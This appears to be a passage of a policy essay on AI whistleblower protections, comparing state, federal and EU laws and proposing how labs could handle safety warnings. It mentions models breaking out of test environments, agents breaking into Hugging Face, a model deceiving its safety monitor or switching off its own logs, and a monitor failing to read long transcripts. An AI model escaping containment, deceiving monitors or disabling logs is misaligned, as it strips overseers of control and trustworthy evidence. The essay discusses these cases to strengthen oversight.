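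Critics say late amendments severely weakened SB 53's protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) reported that early drafts had covered contractors as well as employees. The legislature also cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for outside audits. The bill's sponsor later said he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

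Removing contractors narrowed the law's protection, but legislators also loosened the test for a catastrophic risk. An earlier version required more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, whereas the final law requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Before SB 53, California did not protect anyone at a private AI company who reported a danger that broke no law. "Illusion" therefore seems too strong for a safety researcher who reports a catastrophic risk, though it is fair enough for a contractor who assumed from the headlines that the law covered them.

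Federal action could still weaken SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to block states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). But California was still implementing the law in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) set out choices the state had yet to make, such as how to sort through reports of AI incidents.

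### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 in most ways but has no whistleblower provisions, as Gluck notes. New York needs them less than California did, because its general whistleblower law already covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to the Institute for Law & AI, significant harm to a single person can meet that standard.

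Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its whistleblower rules also start in January 2027 and largely copy California's. Both states protect only covered employees for reporting dangers that break no law. One difference, according to METR's (2026) comparison of frontier AI laws, is that Illinois also bans retaliation against employees who in good faith disclose a violation of the act. The ban doesn't list whom they may tell, so it may protect an employee who goes to the press.

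### The European Union

The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks. The European AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026, and people can report concerns directly to it through an online tool. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have committed not to retaliate against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. They must remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year.

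The legal protection comes from the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. METR notes that it gives enforceable rights to people whose contracts are under EU law, so a researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office but generally can't rely on the directive if their employer then fires them.

The directive covers many more people than SB 53. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy lists contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, job applicants, former employees and people who help someone report. But the report has to concern a potential breach of EU law. The appendix extends this to cases where it is unclear how the law applies, which matters a lot for a law as new as the AI Act.

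European law also protects some disclosures to the public. Someone can go to a journalist if they have already reported to the company or an authority and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit. They can also do this if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or that the authority would expose them to retaliation or let evidence disappear. The 2024 *Right to Warn* letter asked for similar protection when other processes had failed, but did not say who would judge that. A deadline partly answers that question, though people can still dispute whether a company's action was appropriate.

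### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792, on 15 May 2025. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 victims. They could report to a manager, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress. An employee who won a case could get their job back and double their lost pay.

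Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to one phrase in it. The bill protects a report of danger only if it concerns a "failure to appropriately respond" to that danger. An employee would have to show that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. Taken literally, the phrase might even leave the first person to notice a problem unprotected, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond.

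They also note that the bill would not cover the staff of outside evaluators. A METR researcher who discovered that a lab had misreported test results would be neither the lab's employee nor its contractor, since METR is a separate organisation working under its own agreement. Congress has addressed a similar problem in federal contracting, where the law protects subcontractors' employees who report wrongdoing, even though the government never hired them.

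Another gap is compensation for lost shares. The bill would award employees twice their lost wages, but Gitau and colleagues warn that courts disagree about how to treat shares that have not yet vested. At a frontier lab, these shares may be worth more than the employee's salary.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. All three were still proposals in late August, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch were writing. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats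 take over the majority in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to start again.

### A contractor's warning about failing monitoring

Suppose a contractor is testing a lab's new model. The lab uses a second AI system to watch for signs that the model is planning something harmful, and the contractor finds that this system is missing more and more of those signs. No law or company rule sets the share it must catch. The model has hurt nobody, and the contractor can't describe a likely way for it to kill anyone. The contractor reports the problem to a manager at the lab, who ends the contract.

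| Law | Is the contractor protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and general law | No | They cover only employees |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Probably not | Its rule on dangers covers only certain employees |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | It has no whistleblower rules |
| New York's general law | Possibly | It covers contractors, but the danger must be substantial and specific |
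| EU whistleblower directive | Possibly | It covers contractors, but they must be reporting a potential breach of EU law |
| S.1792, if Congress passed it | Possibly | It covers contractors, but the danger must be substantial and specific, and the lab must have responded badly |

So no AI-specific law in force in the United States in December 2026 would protect this contractor. New York's general law offers the best chance. The contractor could argue that a model with failing monitoring is dangerous even if nobody can yet say whom it would hurt, much as a broken smoke alarm is dangerous before there is a fire. The lab would reply that a danger nobody can describe is not specific. A court could reasonably agree with either side.

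In Europe the contractor might be better protected, because the AI Act already requires the lab to reduce the risk of losing control of its models. Someone who sees the monitoring get worse could reasonably suspect a breach, even if the lab turned out to have complied.

Even if the lab hired the contractor as an employee, SB 53 would not apply, because the danger is still not catastrophic. If the failing monitor might foreseeably let the model escape and do $1 billion of damage, the law would protect a covered employee but not the contractor. If the model were deliberately deceiving the monitor in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe, the lab would have to report the incident to the state within 15 days. Any employee could report the lab if it failed to do so.

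OpenAI's policy fits the case better than any of these laws. It covers contractors and includes weak monitoring among its examples of safety concerns. But the contractor might have no way to enforce it, and companies often end contracts early or decline to renew them for ordinary reasons. Going by xAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute, even its internal policy would not cover the report.

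### Narrow or wide coverage

One argument for narrow coverage is that it produces better reports. People who assess catastrophic risks for a living are more likely to recognise one than a contractor who sees a small part of the system. Suppose, as an invented example, that a law protecting only safety staff brings in 20 reports a year, and a law protecting everyone brings in 80.

| | Safety staff only | Everyone |
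|---|---|---|
| Reports | 20 | 80 |
| Reports that are right | 8 | 14 |
| Share that are right | 40% | 18% |

The extra 60 reports reveal 6 more dangers, so each extra danger takes 10 investigations to find, up from 2.5. If an investigation costs $100,000, each extra danger costs $1 million to find, which is cheap if the damage it could cause is anywhere near SB 53's threshold of $1 billion. But this assumes that someone competent investigates all 80 reports. In the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports once protection had brought in more false ones. A state office with few AI experts might do the same.

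Companies also have real secrets, and a contractor may work for several labs in a year. Wide coverage can make it harder to dismiss people who are bad at their jobs.

SB 53 does not protect contractors. If a lab uses them to attack and test its models, as the Institute for Law & AI says frontier companies often do, some of the people most likely to find a problem are unprotected. A rule that covered people according to the work they do would avoid this.

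The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also suggests that narrow definitions leave employees unprotected. In 2010 Senators Grassley and Patrick Leahy complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress amended the act that year to cover subsidiaries. More than a decade after the act passed, the Supreme Court held that it also covered employees of a listed company's contractors, as Gitau and colleagues recount. If AI law takes as long to correct, the people it fails to cover will go unprotected through many generations of models.

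The worry about secrets is a much stronger reason to limit where people can take a report than to limit who can make one. A contractor who tells the attorney general in confidence that a monitor is failing reveals nothing to competitors and doesn't stop a release. Telling a newspaper could expose secrets and stop a release, so it makes sense for the law to require more evidence, or an earlier attempt to report the problem, before protecting that disclosure. SB 53 is strict even about confidential reports, and gives a contractor no protection for telling the attorney general about a danger to a million people.

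## What the cases share and how a lab could handle warnings

In six of the twelve cases below, the people who gave the warning later lost their jobs or important duties, though the reasons are usually disputed. The table separates what happened to the warning from what happened to the person, because an organisation can overrule someone without punishing them.

| Who warned | How specific | How far it got | The warning | The person | Was it right? |
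|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly and McDonald, Thiokol | Precise: no launch below 53°F | Mid-level NASA managers | Disbelieved, then not passed on | Sidelined after testifying | Yes |
| Rocha, NASA | Damage unknown, pictures needed | Engineering managers | Mostly lost on the way | No recorded retaliation | Yes |
| Varret, France | One officer's threat to kill Tutsi | His superiors | No action, reasons unclear | Lost his post over two years later | Yes |
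| Dallaire, UN | Detailed, from one doubtful source | UN headquarters, not the Security Council | Overruled | Kept his command | Largely |
| O'Connor and Scolese, NASA | Precise: foam could hit the shuttle | The Administrator | Overruled | Kept their jobs | Unproven, since the flight landed safely |
| Valve engineers, NASA | Precise: a valve could break again | The full launch review | Heeded | No recorded retaliation | Never tested |
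| Gebru, Google | Several risks of language models | Executives | Overruled | Left, in disputed circumstances | Mostly |
| Jones, Microsoft | Precise and easy to check | Managers, then a regulator and the Senate | Partly heeded | Seems to have kept his job | Yes |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | General: security too weak | Board members | The board pressed executives | Formal warning, later fired, cause disputed | Unclear |
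| Beiermeister, OpenAI | Opposed erotic conversations | Not public | Not public | Fired, cause disputed | Hard to test |
| Astra's testers, OpenAI | Precise: the model's hacking ability | The company's leadership | Heeded | No recorded retaliation | Yes, about the ability |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI | No single warning | Senior colleagues | OpenAI mostly agreed | Fired, cause disputed | Too early to tell |

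These cases are well known, so they can't show how often organisations punish people for warnings. In these cases, though, being right gave people little protection. Precise warnings weren't reliably heeded either. Boisjoly named a part and a temperature and lost the argument, while the valve engineers were about as precise and won theirs.

Organisations fully heeded only two of the warnings, those about the shuttle's valves and Astra's hacking ability. In both cases, nobody had to prove that a disaster would happen, and the people who raised the problem had the job of looking for it. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but a lab could copy both features.

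### Whether punishment follows going outside the chain

Organisations may tolerate a warning to a manager but punish the employee for taking it elsewhere. Three of the six cases fit this theory. Boisjoly's troubles began after he testified, not after he wrote his memo about the seals. Aschenbrenner says that colleagues found his security memo helpful, and that he received the formal warning after he sent it to board members. Korbak says OpenAI objected to the way he communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for speaking out.

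The other three cases fit the pattern poorly. Gebru and Beiermeister objected inside their companies, and Varret lost his post after trying to restrain French trainers under his command. Jones went to a regulator and the Senate and apparently kept his job.

Even a perfect fit would be hard to interpret, because people often go outside only after their managers have rejected the warning, and by then relations may already be bad. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider, so at least ten started inside and later went outside. Beri and Baker do not break down retaliation by who received the report, so we can't tell from their data whether going outside made it worse.

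It may be more accurate to say that all six had got in the way of something management wanted, such as a good relationship with a customer, a foreign policy or a new product, but that also describes many ordinary dismissals. A lab's protections should cover later steps, such as writing to the board or talking to an evaluator, as well as the first conversation with a manager.

### How AI labs differ

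NASA could estimate the risk to Challenger's joints from 24 earlier flights. Labs have no similar record of AI catastrophes to learn from, but they do have near misses. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Near misses are useful evidence, but people can get used to them, as NASA did with burned O-rings.

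Experts still dispute the larger forecasts. Huamani's article is about Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. More than 100 million people saw his posts within a day, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. An executive can reject a forecast like this without being careless or dishonest. A reporting channel will not settle that disagreement, but it is much more useful for narrow questions, such as whether a monitoring system works.

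An AI model can do harm long before its release, whereas a shuttle was dangerous mainly once it launched. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Warnings may therefore come too late if the system for handling them covers only releases.

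Thiokol's engineers risked their careers, but an AI lab employee may also risk shares worth more than everything else they own, as Kokotajlo did. Much of the evidence for a warning may be a trade secret, which makes it hard to explain the danger to an outsider without breaking a rule. The lab itself may worry that a competitor will overtake it within weeks, whereas Thiokol worried about losing a customer.

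### Who has to prove what

Managers expected both Thiokol's engineers and Rocha's team to prove the danger. A lab can avoid this by deciding before the tests what the people who want to release a model must show. For example, they might have to show that the monitoring system catches at least 90 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage, and that it has checked every test run. If any of this evidence is missing, the lab delays the release. An employee who finds a gap in the evidence then has to show only that the gap exists.

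The rule can't require managers to certify that the model is safe. Nobody could prove that, so managers would soon treat signing as a formality.

A lab can look into concerns about AI without overwhelming executives with false alarms, as long as a concern triggers a quick check and only a failed or unfinished check stops the release. At the median rate in NAVEX's data, 1.57 reports per 100 employees, a lab with 4,000 staff would get about 63 reports a year, many of them about personnel matters. Even if concerns about AI added another 100, the lab would get only about two more a week.

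A lab loses more by waiting when a rival is about to release a similar model. If the rival's model is no safer, the delay may not even protect the public. This argument is sometimes right, but it is also very convenient for executives whom the delay hurts. Anthropic's policy sensibly requires executives who rely heavily on this argument to get approval from the board and the trustees.

Long pauses probably need an agreement between companies. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon resigned. This suggests that some of them would accept a joint limit, though calling for one commits them to little until somebody proposes a date.

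### A written objection with a deadline

Several warnings in these cases stopped with someone who had no authority to settle them. Reinartz did not tell Aldrich about Thiokol's objection, and Rocha never sent his strongest email. Other warnings went unanswered. Leon Ray got no reply to his memos about the joint, and Dallaire got none to the draft rules on using force that he sent to New York.

NASA's formal dissent process now deals with much of this, and a lab could use a simpler version. In that version, the employee writes one page that sets out the problem, the evidence, and what would change their mind. It goes straight to the person who makes the final decision. Managers get a copy and can add comments, but can't edit or delay it. The decision-maker has to reply in writing before the release, and say whether they doubt the facts or accept them and think the risk is worth taking. Someone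 can then run another test if the facts are in doubt, or the board can judge whether it agrees that the risk is worth taking.

OpenAI's policy is for managers to "promptly escalate issues". This is a good rule, but it relies on the manager, who was where escalation failed in several of these cases. The word "promptly" also doesn't set a deadline.

Company lawyers may dislike having such objections on file, for the same reason General Motors discouraged its staff from writing "defect". But the company's answer is on file too, and if it was reasonable, the company can show it to a court.

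A written answer doesn't stop a determined executive. NASA's Administrator knew why O'Connor and Scolese objected to the launch in 2006, and launched anyway. The procedure can also become a formality, as some NASA engineers felt it had during the Starliner flight. A lab could check for this by running drills. Once or twice a year, a board member could ask an employee to submit a realistic objection, then see how long it took to reach the chief executive and whether its meaning had changed along the way. The board could also publish how many objections staff had filed, how many were answered on time, and how many changed a decision. If a lab with thousands of employees reports no objections for two years, the most likely explanation is that staff don't trust the process.

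### Where safety staff sit

When Columbia flew, NASA's safety offices depended on the shuttle programme for much of their money. A lab would repeat this mistake if its safety staff worked for the head of product, whose success depends on releasing models. Safety staff should answer to the chief executive or a board committee. They also need their own budget and computers, so that they don't have to ask the product team for machines to test its claims.

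Stix and colleagues propose creating an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. These would use technical monitoring and human review to enforce the company's safety policy on models that only its staff use. They would also supervise decisions to start using such models, which matters because these models have no release date to prompt a review.

Separate safety staff may know less about a model than the people building it, and might object to things they don't understand. Moving engineers between the two groups every year or two would help. The safety team also isn't fully independent if the chief executive can abolish it, so a board committee should have to approve large cuts to the team and the dismissal of its head.

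### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about whether its rules on sensitive information were clear. Korbak and colleagues warned that if someone can now be fired for conduct that was normal last month, everyone is "left guessing where the line is".

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to study how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and read models' raw reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's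 refusals. Disputes can go to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding looks bad.

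These terms largely address the worry about leaks, but they also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets, and Transluce can't publish results about internal models, although the board's committee will get everything. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

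Employees who talk to these evaluators need a separate rule for what they can share. For instance, a lab could let staff discuss any test or incident within the agreed scope of the evaluation, but require written approval to share design details of unreleased models. It could forbid staff to share a model itself or instructions for a weapon. A named person would have to answer requests for approval within one working day. The lab could not discipline someone for a conversation the rule allowed, and changes to the rule would apply only to later conversations.

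*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants evaluators to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This makes sense for a security flaw that hackers could exploit, but any agreement to delay publication should set a final date. Otherwise, a company could keep an embarrassing report private by never finishing the repair.

### Reviewing dismissals after a warning

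Thiokol restored McDonald and Boisjoly to their positions, at least officially, only after senators protested. Most employees can't count on that kind of help, so a lab could require an outside review before it dismisses or demotes anyone who has filed a warning in the past year or worked with an evaluator. The board would choose the reviewer, perhaps a retired judge, and the review would take no more than ten working days.

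The reviewer would look at the employee's earlier appraisals, when and why the investigation started, and how the company had treated colleagues who did the same thing. The company could immediately cut off the employee's access to its systems, in case they really were leaking secrets, but it would keep paying them and vesting their shares. Aschenbrenner's case showed that even a few weeks of vesting can matter a great deal.

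A review like this might have settled some of the argument over that dismissal. Aschenbrenner says a team at OpenAI went through all his communications before accusing him of leaking. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz concludes that if this account is true and complete, the accusation was at best a pretext, because the search had found nothing worse. The inference is reasonable, but only someone with access to the file, as a reviewer would have, could check whether the account is complete.

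Someone who expects to be fired could file a warning to delay it, but they would gain only two weeks' pay, and the reviewer could finish quickly if the company had started disciplinary proceedings before the warning. A short review also gives people less reason to invent dangers than a rule that bans firing them, like the one in Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment.

The reviewer shouldn't expect pure motives, though. Beri and Baker found that at least a third of their whistleblowers seemed to have a grudge and at least 87% seemed to have a moral reason, so some seemed to have both. An employee who dislikes their manager may still be right that the monitoring system is broken. OpenAI's policy protects concerns raised "in good faith", and the sensible reading is that the person has to believe the concern, whatever they think of their manager.

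### Someone outside to tell

Dallaire's superiors decided what the Security Council heard about his informant, and executives can likewise filter what their board and regulators hear. Koch's article, an opinion piece by people who help AI whistleblowers, argues that companies that police themselves share only what they want to. It points out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. In September OpenAI signed a White House accord that includes a promise to work with an independent evaluator. President Trump called the accord's commitments "morally binding".

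Beri and Baker propose a government office to receive reports from the whole AI industry. They make ten recommendations:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty that results from their report.
2. Set penalties high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Ban retaliation, and ideally look for it without waiting for complaints.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
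5. Let people report anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect the office's computers so that nobody can steal whistleblowers' names.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports well.
8. Advertise it through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust in it, for example with endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Advise people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report.

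The proposal bases its rewards on the SEC's, which are 10–30% of the penalty, and suggests that AI whistleblowers may need more because they give up such lucrative careers. But, as with the False Claims Act, an engineer whose warning prevented the harm would get nothing. For such warnings, the advice, anonymity and staffing matter more. At least 40% of the whistleblowers in the sample had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

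The SEC shows how many warnings staff may have to handle. It received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. Many of the other tips may have been accurate, since a tip can be right without leading to a penalty. But critics say that only 30–50 employees sort through the tips, which is 500 or more each.

Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm as long as they rarely lead to penalties. If they often did, companies would expect to be fined whether or not they obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey it. This is a good argument for a regulator that issues fines, but one that could halt a release would have to be more careful, because even a short investigation of a false report could be expensive for the company.

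Reporting to an office bound to secrecy would reveal much less than going to a newspaper, and employees can often leave out the dangerous details. For example, a researcher can report that a monitoring system missed 30 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage without explaining how to get past it. California's SB 53 already lets some lab employees report catastrophic risks to the attorney general, but it doesn't create an office with the technical staff to check those reports.

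### Thirty-six hours before a release

In this invented example, a lab plans to release a model at 9 a.m. on Thursday. Its case for release includes the statement that a monitoring system found no signs of sabotage in 10,000 test runs. At 9 p.m. on Tuesday, a researcher discovers that a software update three weeks earlier made the monitor stop reading long transcripts partway through, so it has read only 6,000 of the runs in full.

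If those 6,000 had been a random sample, finding no sabotage would mean the rate was probably below 1 in 2,000. But the unread runs are the longest and hardest tasks, where a model has the most opportunity to misbehave, so the clean result is weak evidence about them. Thiokol's managers similarly could learn little from the flights with damaged O-rings without comparing them to the flights with no damage.

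Suppose first that the lab has a weak structure. The researcher tells a manager, who works for the head of product, about the unread runs. On Wednesday morning the manager asks whether the model did anything wrong in them, and the researcher doesn't know. The manager adds a line near the end of the release notes about "incomplete coverage of long tasks". That afternoon, the head of product tells the chief executive that there are no open problems. The researcher considers telling an outside evaluator who works down the hall, but doesn't know whether that is allowed. The lab promises to acknowledge hotline reports within two business days, OpenAI's target for reports of misconduct, so a reply might not come until Friday, and the lab releases the model on schedule.

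Nobody in this version lies or threatens anyone, and most of the people involved probably expect the model to be fine. OpenAI's staff expected the same in 2024, according to the Sun Journal, when the company squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week despite employees' complaints. When everyone expects a model to pass, a missing test result seems like a paperwork problem.

In a lab with a strong structure, the researcher files a one-page objection at 9:30 p.m. It goes to the chief executive and to the safety team's on-call engineer, who confirms the fault within an hour. The rules require the monitor to have checked every run, so the release is on hold unless the chief executive signs an exception. At midnight, the safety team starts running the monitor on the 4,000 unchecked transcripts, using its own computers. The run finishes at 4 p.m. on Wednesday, with 60 transcripts flagged. Four people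 divide these up, spend about ten minutes on each, and finish by 6:30 p.m.

If all 60 turn out to be harmless, the lab has had one bad night because of the warning and can still release the model on Thursday morning. The lab delays the release if five of them show the model switching off its own logs.

The decision is harder if reading the transcripts would take three days and delay the release by two days. Suppose each day of delay costs the lab $5 million, and there is a 2% chance that the transcripts reveal a serious problem that the lab would then fix. Waiting is worthwhile if the problem would otherwise do more than $500 million of damage. But for a chief executive who puts the chance at 0.1%, waiting is worthwhile only if the damage would exceed $10 billion, so they might reasonably go ahead. No procedure can settle which estimate is right, but a written answer shows which one the chief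 executive used. The board's safety committee can read it before Thursday and delay the release if it disagrees.

If the lab releases the model anyway, its rules for outside evaluators allow the researcher to tell the evaluator that 4,000 runs were not fully read. If the lab later accuses the researcher of opening transcripts without permission, an outside reviewer will look at the file before anyone loses a job.

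The model's use inside the lab is also urgent. If the lab's own engineers have been using it for long tasks under the same monitor, much of its activity has gone unread for three weeks. On Tuesday night, the safety team should first limit what the model can do inside the company, before anyone argues about Thursday's release.
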